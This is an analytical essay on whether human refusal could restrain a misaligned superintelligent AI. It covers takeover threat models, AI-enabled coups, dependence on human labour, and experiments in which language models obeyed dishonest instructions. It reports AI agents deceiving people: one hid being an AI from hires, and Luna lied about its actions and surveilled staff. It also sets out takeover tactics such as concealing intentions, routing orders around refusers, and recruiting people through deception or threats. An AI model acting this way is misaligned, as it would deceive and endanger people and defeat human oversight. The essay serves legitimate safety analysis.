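# Whether human refusal can hold back a superintelligent AI

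## The dispute and what would decide it

Human refusal means people declining to follow orders or do work that someone seeking control depends on. It has limited rulers throughout history, since no ruler can police a city or run a railway alone. An AI that set out to take control of human affairs would begin as software in data centres. People run the power stations that supply those data centres, replace the broken parts and make the chips. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether these people could limit an AI far more capable than any person by refusing to work.

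The worry is that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might attempt a takeover, gaining control over human affairs in a way people cannot reverse. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the usual reason for expecting this. Even without malice, an AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, controls resources and nobody can change its goals.

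The answer depends a good deal on how capable the AI is. Early transformative AI is the first AI able to radically change the economy or research, and its abilities are roughly at or somewhat above the level of human experts. Superintelligence is far more capable. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), used the word for any intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every field they care about. MIRI's definition also requires the AI to substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Read strictly, that definition settles part of the question in advance, because an AI that needed human staff to keep a power station running would hardly surpass humanity economically. Bostrom's definition is better for asking whether human labour would still matter, because it concerns only thinking, and an AI could meet it without owning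 any robots or factories.

Researchers usually propose measures for restraining possibly misaligned models with early transformative AI in mind. Such systems might already be dangerous. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky describes how AIs of roughly human ability could win through numbers and resources, without the superhuman powers of research and persuasion that people usually imagine. The harder question is whether human refusal that held back these early systems would also hold back a superintelligent one.

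### A short wait or a long one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, think human refusal could not hold back a superintelligent AI for long. The main claim of their book, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Their first reason for expecting a superintelligence to outgrow its need for people is speed. MIRI describes a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times the normal pace, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking in a week.

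An obvious objection is that experiments do not speed up along with thought, and that many of them need human hands. MIRI grants that experiments do not speed up in this way. A car a hundred times faster does not make the weekly shopping a hundred times faster, because the traffic and the time in the shop stay the same. But a designer can get by with fewer tests. Software developers try several designs a day because each test is quick and easy, whereas space probe designers plan and simulate at length because real tests are so expensive. A very fast mind would experience every test as a long wait, so it would work like the probe designers. It would also favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which complete experiments far faster than human-scale equipment. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds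 that a fast thinker could combine many tests into one and untangle the confusing data afterwards, or have a laboratory make a tool so that it no longer has to send requests to slow human staff.

The argument then moves to machinery that needs no people. Yudkowsky's best-known illustration begins with an AI ordering proteins from a laboratory. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the book's website, bases this step on a judgement that inventing such machinery is mostly a matter of thinking and that testing need not take very long. The page calls this a best guess, and it is the least supported part of the case. The comparison with space probes works well where engineers know the physics well enough to simulate it, and even then a probe takes years to build. No analogy can settle the empirical question of how much of molecular engineering a superintelligence could simulate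 and how much it would have to try out.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humanity would lose even to a superintelligence with no general ability to build things atom by atom, and the takeover scenario in their book assumes no such ability. Their conclusion is therefore less vulnerable to criticism of nanotechnology than critics sometimes suppose. But an AI without that ability would need human work for longer, so their case requires that it could obtain this work by payment, deception or threat.

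Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and has covered robotics for years, makes a careful case for the long view in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Lee allows that the cognitive skills might arrive soon, but he doubts that progress in the physical world will be as quick, because in his experience everything there takes longer than people expect. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot point to a missing breakthrough in the hardware. He suspects a mixture of poor reliability, repairs, the human labour of maintenance and thin profits. Similarly, the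 software in Waymo's driverless taxis basically works, but the firm still needs years to build up its fleet and win regulators' approval.

Construction times support the same conclusion. According to Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete. An AI that needed a chain of new plants, each supplying the next, would have to wait several times that long unless it could build them at the same time or much faster than people do. Lee's median estimate is that AI that doesn't need people is fifty years away.

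Lee's examples carry over to a superintelligence only partly. Starship had to make money and Waymo had to satisfy regulators, but an AI trying to take control might ignore both constraints. Worn-out motors and the need for someone to fix them would still hinder it as much as they hinder a start-up. Lee also concedes that enough very capable AI would probably "figure something out", though he thinks the solution could plausibly be a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra and Lee say they disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology.

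Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* explains why evidence about intelligence alone will not answer that. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds it quite plausible that AIs would far surpass human experts once they had automated AI research. The further claim that they could then build futuristic technologies within a couple of years assumes that the main obstacle is a shortage of brilliant workers. If something else holds a technology back, the wait depends on how hard that technology is to develop, and a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe. Someone who fully expects superintelligence can therefore still side with Lee.

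A few writers would reject the premise of this dispute. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent, and predicts that AI's economic and social effects will take decades. On this view, people would keep their power to refuse for a long time, but the AI they faced would never be the kind that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

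### Whether limits on a superintelligence are hopeless

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between preventing an AI takeover by shaping what the AI wants and preventing it by limiting the AI's options, meaning what it is in a position to do. An AI's options depend on both its abilities and its surroundings. Human refusal limits those options because other people's conduct is part of the AI's surroundings. For example, an AI has fewer routes to power in a world where no head of state would help it.

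Many writers on AI risk have treated such limits as useless against a superintelligence. They reason that perhaps only another superintelligence could stop one, and that the two might then combine against the people they were supposed to serve. Carlsmith finds this worryingly plausible but not obvious, and he believes the assumption has led the field to neglect limits on options, especially for AIs near the human level. But he expects that people with help from only fairly weak AIs would fail to block a full superintelligence, because it could find plans no person would think of and carry them out in ways no person would notice in time.

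The second of these abilities is a particular problem for refusal, since people can refuse only what they recognise. A technician who receives an ordinary work order, for ordinary pay, has no reason to turn it down. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions and make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can win outright. A capable AI would avoid giving the kind of openly monstrous order that people often imagine a soldier refusing.

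Carlsmith makes another observation that helps the case for refusal. The classic argument for AI takeover leans heavily on the premise that the AI could succeed easily, by many different routes. Without that premise the AI has to weigh the chance of failure, how bad failure would be, and what it could gain by cooperating. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let *S* be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one and *B* the value of its best peaceful alternative. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt pays only when

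*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Suppose the AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 60. It then needs a better than 60 per cent chance of winning for an attempt to be worthwhile. If refusal cut its chance from 95 per cent to 50, it would do better not to try, even though half of all attempts would still succeed. So refusal can deter the AI without making success impossible. The effect shrinks when peaceful cooperation offers the AI little. If cooperation were worth only 5, a 6 per cent chance of winning would be enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

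### The dependence period

Human refusal can matter only while an AI could take control with people's labour but not without it. This can be called the dependence period. Refusal makes no difference to an AI that is too weak to attempt a takeover or to one that no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the period to be short, and Lee expects it to be long.

The dependence period runs from when an AI can first attempt a takeover to when AIs can survive without humans, so a forecast of the second date alone does not give its length. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, partly because companies are already trying to automate physical work as well as mental work. If they succeed, businesses could have bought many of the robots an AI would need, for ordinary commercial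 reasons, before any superintelligence exists to misuse them. The dependence period might then be very short even without a leap in molecular engineering. Lee's fifty years could also include a long dependence period or hardly any, depending on when an AI first becomes able to attempt a takeover.

How much people could achieve by refusing depends on which people the AI needs, for how long, and how easily it could replace them. The answers differ widely among an army, a contract laboratory and a chip factory.

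Working out whose refusal matters means identifying the jobs an AI depends on. Certain engineers and their suppliers keep a chip plant running, for example. Cotra would like to know how many people it takes to sustain an AI population of a given size. The number matters because a large workforce is hard to bribe or frighten, but if a job needs only a handful of people, a few willing helpers may be enough, however many others refuse.

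People who refuse can be replaced by other people as well as by machines. One guard's refusal achieves little if the next applicant accepts the post. Skilled people are harder to replace, but an AI could reduce that advantage by supplying the skill itself. Cotra imagines unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI tells them what to do. Anyone with working hands could do such a job. Experts are harder to replace if their know-how isn't in any textbook or training set, as long as the AI hasn't learned the same things by trial and error.

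Much of the disagreement about how long an AI would need people comes from considering different routes to independence. Along any one route, the AI needs people until every indispensable job has a substitute, so machines that do 99 per cent of the work still leave it dependent on whoever does the rest. But the AI can take whichever route frees it soonest. Lee looks at the industrial economy and the jobs there that would be replaced last, while Yudkowsky and Soares look for a route that bypasses most of those jobs. Both sides can be right about the routes they consider, so a long list of tasks that robots cannot do is evidence against a short period of dependence only if no faster route exists.

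### Delay, control and survival

A barrier that holds for ten years and then fails only delays an AI. The delay is useful if people use the time, for example to discover that the AI is misaligned and shut it down. If they suspect nothing, a patient AI loses little by waiting and may even gain, because people would spend those years building robots and automated factories for their own purposes. To stop the AI rather than delay it, people would also have to refuse to build their own replacements, but that work looks like any other job to those who do it.

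Controlling people is also different from surviving without them. Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough machinery to survive and multiply if every human died. She calls this a late milestone, and it seems to her a requirement for deliberately driving humanity extinct. An AI that killed the people who ran its power stations before it could run them itself would soon lose power. Lee thinks that an AI could in theory govern a society a decade or more before robots could do everything that humans do, by making every high-level decision and having people with earpieces carry them out. He doubts that people would put up with this, or at least hopes they would not. Such an AI would depend on human labour every day, as every human government has, and its rule would last as long as enough people kept obeying.

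## Soldiers and police who can refuse, and machines that replace them

Enforcers are people who coerce others on a ruler's behalf, such as soldiers, police officers and prison guards. One person can order a square cleared, but generals, staff officers, drivers and platoon commanders must each help carry out the order. Any of them can refuse openly, or stall by feigning illness, asking for the order in writing or driving slowly.

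How much these refusals matter depends on how many of the available units the ruler needs. Suppose a ruler has twelve regiments, and each has a 70 per cent chance of obeying a particular order, whatever the others do. If the plan requires all twelve, the ruler has about a 1.4 per cent chance of getting them. If any four are enough, the chance is above 99.8 per cent.

A coup can require very few soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a few people might use AI to seize a state, mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army stands aside. Soldiers may do so because they fear bloodshed, think the coup is popular, or don't understand what is happening until it is too late.

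Real soldiers' decisions depend on one another, unlike those of the regiments in the example. A lone refuser risks prison, but no ruler can easily imprison most of an army, so each soldier considers what the others seem likely to do. Sociologists describe this with threshold models. Suppose the first of ten officers will refuse whatever happens, the second will refuse once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up refusing. If the first officer is replaced with one who obeys, nobody refuses, although the other nine are exactly as reluctant as before. A ruler therefore has good reason to keep the first refusal quiet.

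### General Xu Qinxian in Beijing, 1989

In May 1989, China's leaders ordered troops into Beijing against pro-democracy demonstrators. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into the city. A military court tried him in secret the next year, and China's leaders kept his refusal quiet for decades. A six-hour video of the trial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025).

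The English transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) includes Xu's account of the afternoon of 18 May, when he came from hospital to the regional headquarters. His superiors told him to send 15,000 people and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, with weapons and ammunition, to arrive by 20 May. He asked what the "other weapons" on the list were, and they told him heavy machine guns. Xu objected that this was a mass political movement, which the leadership should deal with mainly by political means. If it had to use force, he said, the police should be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said the lines were clear in combat, but here the army and the common people were mixed together.

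Xu did not try to stop the operation. When his superiors insisted that the order go through him, he answered that they had appointed him and could dismiss him. He telephoned the order to the army's political commissar, Wang Fuyi. According to Wang, Xu added that he could not command and that the others should decide who would. In court, Xu said that the unit should carry out the order but that he personally had been unwilling to take part. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and distinguished it from obstructing the troops or inciting rebellion.

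The army entered the capital without him roughly two weeks later and opened fire on civilians on 3–4 June, as NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General's Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* recounts. Xu got five years in prison, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* describes as relatively lenient.

Xu was easy to replace because his job in the operation was to pass an order down and direct the people below him. He passed it down, and others could direct them. Even if his whole army had stayed in barracks, the leadership would have had other troops. His own notes from the briefing mention a deployment of 50,000, of which the 38th Group Army was to supply less than a third. The prosecutor claimed that Xu had seriously interfered with the deployment, but the evidence of consequences he read out consisted of foreign news reports and of leaflets from Tiananmen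 Square that called Xu a hero of democracy. The authorities seem to have worried less about losing one general than about other officers following him.

Xu's case alone can't establish how often refusal fails. Davidson and colleagues cite research finding that soldiers often refuse to assist in coups, and they attribute the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Xu's case does show that refusers can succeed only if there are enough of them, they hold posts that the ruler can't quickly refill, and they know about each other. An AI seeking control would try to prevent all three conditions. With access to officers' messages, for example, it could estimate which of them would refuse an order and send it through others.

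### Whether machines refuse

A ruler could also replace the officers with machines, but this would help only if the machines obeyed more readily. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models respond to dishonest instructions. It used a standard honesty test in which participants see a die roll and report the result, earning more for higher numbers. The researchers had 390 people write instructions telling someone else how to report the rolls, then gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to OpenAI's GPT-4. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Some writers asked for honest reports, while others asked the agent to cheat as much as possible by reporting a six every time.

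In a second experiment, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, knowing that 35 per cent of what they declared would go to the Red Cross as tax. As before, agents received instructions written by other people. Full cheating meant declaring nothing.

The share of fully dishonest instructions that each kind of agent carried out appears in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*:

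| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time, so carelessness does not explain the gap. Wording does not explain it either, because when the researchers gave each group the instructions written for the other, many people still refused to cheat and the machines still obeyed.

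Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse. With no warning against cheating in the prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of requests for full cheating on die rolls, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 per cent. General reminders about fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's usual response but not that of the other three. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions. This is a poor safeguard against rulers, because a ruler who wanted obedience would leave the ban out.

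All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. How easily a sentence changed the models' behaviour is more informative. Developers can make a model more or less obedient far more easily than an army can retrain its soldiers.

The experiments only distantly resemble the use of armed force. Misreporting a die roll hurts nobody the agent can see, and an agent who refused lost only a small bonus. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see the victims, which should make refusal more likely, but also faces training, pressure from comrades and the threat of court martial, which should make it less likely. The 42 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how many soldiers would shoot. The agents also decided alone, so the experiments don't capture how seeing one soldier refuse encourages others to do the same.

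Other experiments in the series tested the people who give orders. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest. When they delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, only 12 to 16 per cent were. They never had to tell the machine to lie. A human subordinate given a vague goal still has to work out what it requires, and may then refuse to do it.

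Copies of one model also tend to respond alike, whereas the human agents disagreed with each other, and this difference matters more than the average rate of obedience. If the same model controls all twelve regiments in the earlier example and has a 70 per cent chance of accepting the order, the ruler gets either every regiment or none. If the plan needs all twelve, the chance of success rises from 1.4 per cent to 70. If it needs only four, the chance falls from over 99.8 per cent to 70. An army of machines trained to reject illegal orders could therefore be a better barrier than an army of people, because there would be no willing deputy to replace a machine that refused. But the training would have to withstand determined attack. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader with a lot of computing power could search aggressively for arguments that persuade military AI to go along with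 a coup. Xu's superiors had no way to test so many arguments on him.

### Rule without human cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* notes that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to bring in money, and that this dependence spreads power through society. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. A ruler with such systems could do without reluctant humans before a coup, and without the coup's human supporters afterwards. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

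Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A head of state might persuade the armed forces to buy systems that put his orders above the law. Someone at an AI company might give the systems a secret loyalty that they would hide during testing and act on later. An attacker might hack machines that many units already use. Or someone might use AI to design and build a new force in secret, without the human workers who would give the project away today. The first three routes work only if the state has automated part of its forces, though part may be enough, since some coups have needed few troops.

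The argument depends on armed forces adopting such machines without adequate safeguards. The report acknowledges that militaries are cautious and will be under pressure to make their AI follow the law, but predicts that competition will overcome this caution, particularly in a crisis, when the danger of a coup would seem speculative next to the danger of losing a war. Safeguards are also difficult to design. Today's military AI only follows instructions and leaves legal judgement to human operators. To guard against coups, it would sometimes have to refuse a leader who insisted that an order was legal, and commanders may not trust a machine to make that judgement.

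Generals have a selfish reason to resist these machines, which somewhat weakens the case. An officer corps that buys robots loyal only to the president gives up its own ability to refuse orders, and officers may understand this better than anyone. But they would buy the robots one system at a time, each with a sound military justification.

The report is mainly about human rulers, but much of its reasoning also applies to misaligned AI. According to the report, a coup might succeed with the help of AI that only pretended to be loyal, and the AI might later seize power for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the online post that announced the report, argued that the coup leader would be badly placed to prevent this because he would have to trust the AI with the seizure of power and couldn't easily use people to supervise it, since most people would oppose the coup. Another commenter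 thought the AI might keep using humans for a while as it gathered strength, in which case the leader could go on believing that he was in charge.

### Two states facing the same AI

Two hypothetical states face the same misaligned AI and differ only in their enforcers. In the first, people serve as soldiers, police and guards. In the second, AI-controlled robots and drones have replaced them, and the misaligned AI either already controls these machines or can hack them. People still run the power stations, factories and repair shops in both states.

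| The AI's level | Human forces | Automated forces |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Takeover probably fails | AI can seize the state but may not be able to keep it |
| Superintelligent, without its own industry | AI needs enforcers and workers | AI needs workers, whom it can coerce |
| Superintelligent, with its own industry | AI needs nobody | AI needs nobody |

Automating the military and police changes the outcome most when the AI is about as capable as a human expert. Against human forces, such an AI has to win over commanders who might report it, and once exposed it can't stop the police from entering its data centre. Its best hope is to convince soldiers that others have already joined its side. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, plotters hack an AI system that officers use for advice, and it tells all of them at once that the coup already has broad support in the military. An AI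 could use this tactic for itself, but it would still need some soldiers to occupy the buildings. If the forces are automated and under its control, it needs no human soldiers, and it commands the machines that replaced the police who would have shut it down. It still depends on people to generate its electricity and repair its robots. It can threaten them, but frightened workers can stall and sabotage, and an AI of this level can't quickly replace them.

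A superintelligence without its own industry would be much better than humans at deceiving people. In a state with human soldiers and police, it might achieve a lot with forged orders and invented emergencies. Open violence would still be risky, because the soldiers would see what they were taking part in and might refuse. The AI would do better to wait until it had machines of its own, so the possibility of refusal would delay it even if nobody ever refused.

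In the automated state, machines have already replaced soldiers and police. How much this shortens the dependence period depends on which jobs are hardest to replace. If the AI would need ten years to replace the enforcers and four to replace everyone else, a ready-made army cuts the period from ten years to four. If it would need four years for the enforcers and ten for everyone else, it depends on people for ten years with or without the army, but it can use the army during that time to hold power station staff at gunpoint and guard its data centres against everyone else. An army of general-purpose robots, unlike a fleet of attack drones, could end the dependence period altogether if the robots could also lay cables and change transformers.

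Once a superintelligence has its own power stations, factories and robots, neither state can stop it by refusal. Human soldiers could still fight it, but they would have no orders from it to refuse.

Automating the army matters if a superintelligence has no industry of its own. Such an AI would first have to get through a period of building in which people could still discover its aims and switch it off. It may well manage this, since it would be good at hiding what it was doing, but a state that hands it an army removes much of the risk, and with it much of the AI's reason not to attack. In the earlier calculation, a fall in the chance of success from 95 per cent to 50 was enough to deter the AI. If human enforcers account for that difference, replacing them would lead an AI that would have cooperated to attack instead. An AI that already had its own industry would win whether or not the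 army was automated. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say the same of any superintelligence, since they expect humanity to lose even to one that can't build things atom by atom.

Keeping human forces in a single country would not be enough, though. An AI could take over whichever state automated its army first and use that army against the others. Governments that keep human forces because soldiers can refuse orders would also worry about losing wars to governments with automated armies. Davidson and colleagues expect this same competitive pressure to drive automation.

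### How far armed forces had automated by late 2026

In late 2026 armed forces still looked much more like those of the first state than those of the second, though they did have weapons that used AI. At UN talks in November, more than 100 countries pushed for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, citing AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East (Mills, 2026, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*). The term "AI-powered" doesn't specify how much the AI decides. The talks concerned weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*), but governments and experts still have no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*).

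A drone has no crew on board, but its remote pilot can decline to fire, much as a soldier can. If software chooses the target and fires, nobody can refuse at that moment, although people still have to load, launch and repair the weapon. There seems to be no public count of how often weapons have fired without a human decision.

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, as Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command. A Pentagon memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial operational capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs legislation, so the date could slip. The memo also called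 for guidance to the armed services on robotics career fields. The Pentagon evidently expects to need trained people to run its machines, and those people could refuse, though one operator may come to control machines that do the work of many soldiers.

Political limits on automation were weak. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign once. The UN talks produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries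 taking part will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for a hacker to stage a coup with them. Military plans in late 2026 were mostly for drones and other unmanned weapons, which can destroy a building or kill a chosen person. Holding a country also requires searching houses, guarding prisoners and staffing checkpoints for years, and an AI in 2026 would have needed people to do this.

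## People who would work for an AI

An AI that controls no soldiers still needs people to lay cables, drive lorries and replace failed servers. Most people might refuse if they knew the work would help an AI take control. A common reply is that the AI needs only enough people to do the work, and it can choose from several billion, including many who badly want the money or don't know what the job is for.

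An AI could get human labour in five ways. It could pay people, deceive them, persuade them to take its side, threaten them, or wait for a company or government to put it in charge of existing staff. To refuse, a person has to know that something is wrong and care about it more than about what they would lose by refusing. If the AI can easily find someone else, other people have to refuse too. Pay and threats give people more to lose by refusing, deception keeps them ignorant, and persuasion changes what they want. When an institution hands over its staff, the main obstacle to refusal is coordination, because one grid engineer who objects changes nothing.

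### Pay

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, invites AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to hire people for jobs that need a body. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two such jobs. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. In fact, Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the site, had hired them. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, though the advertisement gave no reason for the task. People will evidently do an odd job without knowing its purpose, although they have little reason to ask when the job is as harmless as a walk.

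It is unclear how many of the employers are AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through interfaces meant for software, but a person can use those too. The site's labels did not help, because 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99, were labelled "human". In October Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, told Pérez Colomé that 676 of 779 listings were labelled as human and 72 as an agent or bot, and that nobody could verify either label from public data. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, said that most listings came from people who run or use agents.

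Whether refusal works depends more on the number of applicants. The listings that Mehta and Deshkumar studied drew 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing, and the median payment was $25 per worker. Suppose 29 people would normally apply for a task, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing on learning that an AI wants it done. The chance that at least one accepts is still about 95 per cent. To block a simple errand, nearly everyone who could do it has to refuse, and strangers applying separately through a website have no way to agree to this.

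The site was much worse at getting work done than at attracting workers. Only 37 of the 303 listings were marked "completed", and 35 of those listed no hired worker. A reporter earned nothing in two days, as the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) suggests. In March a content creator filmed himself freeing a lobster into the sea for a bot called Klawfman, then complained that he had worked for two days without pay. The bot's human handlers insisted that they had sent the $270, according to Futurism's *Liberation Day* (2026), which also points out that people were involved in the supposedly automated job.

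A superintelligence would presumably pay on time, so these failures are weak evidence about how well it could hire. The supply of applicants is better evidence, though only for small jobs. RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026, but creating a profile takes much less commitment than agreeing to work nights at a power station.

### Deception

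Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how the company's office agent, Bengt, hired a man named Vadim to assemble a gym. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through a camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. It did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. When the company rang him afterwards, Vadim said he had guessed that his employer was a bot from the way it sounded on the phone. He thought it was funny and had no complaints.

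Another of the company's agents, Luna, runs a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and interviewed job applicants by phone. It withheld the fact that it was an AI when it judged that saying so would make hiring harder, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* reports that it told applicants who asked. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records that Luna also lied about what it had done in the shop, monitored its staff and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

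Luna evidently expected some applicants to back out if they knew their employer was an AI. Vadim knew and carried on, which suggests that forcing AIs to identify themselves would prevent less than one might hope. He had no reason to object to a gym, but a dangerous AI could tell every worker that it is an AI and still hide what the work is for. On RentAHuman, as Mehta and Deshkumar note, workers see a description of the task but not its purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent which can hire people gains their physical abilities, such as driving, moving objects and meeting others face to face.

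If no single worker sees enough to become suspicious, refusal has to come from someone who sees several tasks at once, such as a bank, a supplier or the company that runs the marketplace. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules for screening out abusive listings, which flagged 52 of the 303 with one false alarm. The site had no such checks at the time. But such rules catch tasks that look bad on their own, and a careful AI would post tasks that each look harmless.

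People who work for an AI every day learn more about it than people who run one errand. At a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs opened in April 2026, the AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the staff eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see Mona's stranger purchases. The baristas were correcting their manager, not resisting it. A more competent AI would make fewer such mistakes, but people who share a workplace can still tell each other what they notice, which the person walking in circles in Porto could not do.

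### Promises and threats

An AI might also recruit people who know they are helping an AI. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky imagines AIs telling people, truthfully, that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. The helpers could rent servers and buy property in their own names. This would give the AIs a headquarters that officially belonged to humans, so the authorities might not recognise the danger. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs could threaten people in key positions, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs.

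Someone who hears such a promise could refuse without uncovering anything, simply out of loyalty to other people or doubt that the AI will keep its word. The doubt is reasonable, because little may force the AI to reward its helpers once it no longer needs them. But people who expect the AI to win whatever they do might join it anyway, just as officers join a coup that seems to have already succeeded.

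A person under threat usually knows that something is wrong and wants to refuse, but needs protection to do it safely. Threats also become riskier for the AI as it makes more of them, because every victim might talk. If each victim has a 2 per cent chance of going to the police, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 82 per cent with ten victims and about one in 24,000 with 500. Blackmail might therefore work on a few executives, but it is a poor way to recruit the hundreds of workers a mine might need in a country where the police are still independent.

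Sceptics of takeover scenarios doubt that an AI could inspire much loyalty. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers partly through personal presence, while an AI has only text, sound and video. If it used a human figurehead, it would depend on that person. Defenders of the scenarios reply that some people with no title have ruled through those who had one, and that AI systems get a lot of practice talking to people. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and publicly argued its case.

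The LaMDA case involved only one engineer and no attempt to start a mass movement. The sceptics' objection seems strong against an AI that wants people to die for it, but weaker against one that wants them to maintain electrical transformers for good wages, since most employers don't need their workers to be devoted to them.

### Work that institutions hand over

The people easiest for an AI to direct may be those who already work for a hospital, bank or power company. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay whose views are its author's and not necessarily the institute's, argues that a superintelligence would not need to seize important systems, because people would willingly put it in charge of them. It gives the example of two investment firms with equally powerful trading AIs. One employs a team to check and understand every recommendation, while the other just follows the advice.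 If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more. Competition therefore rewards the firms that supervise least, and the first AI able to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy.

Removing the AI would then do serious harm. In the essay's example, AI raises the number of lives a hospital saves from one hundred a week to two hundred. Saving one hundred was normal before the AI arrived, but anyone who later proposes switching it off is proposing to let a hundred more patients die every week.

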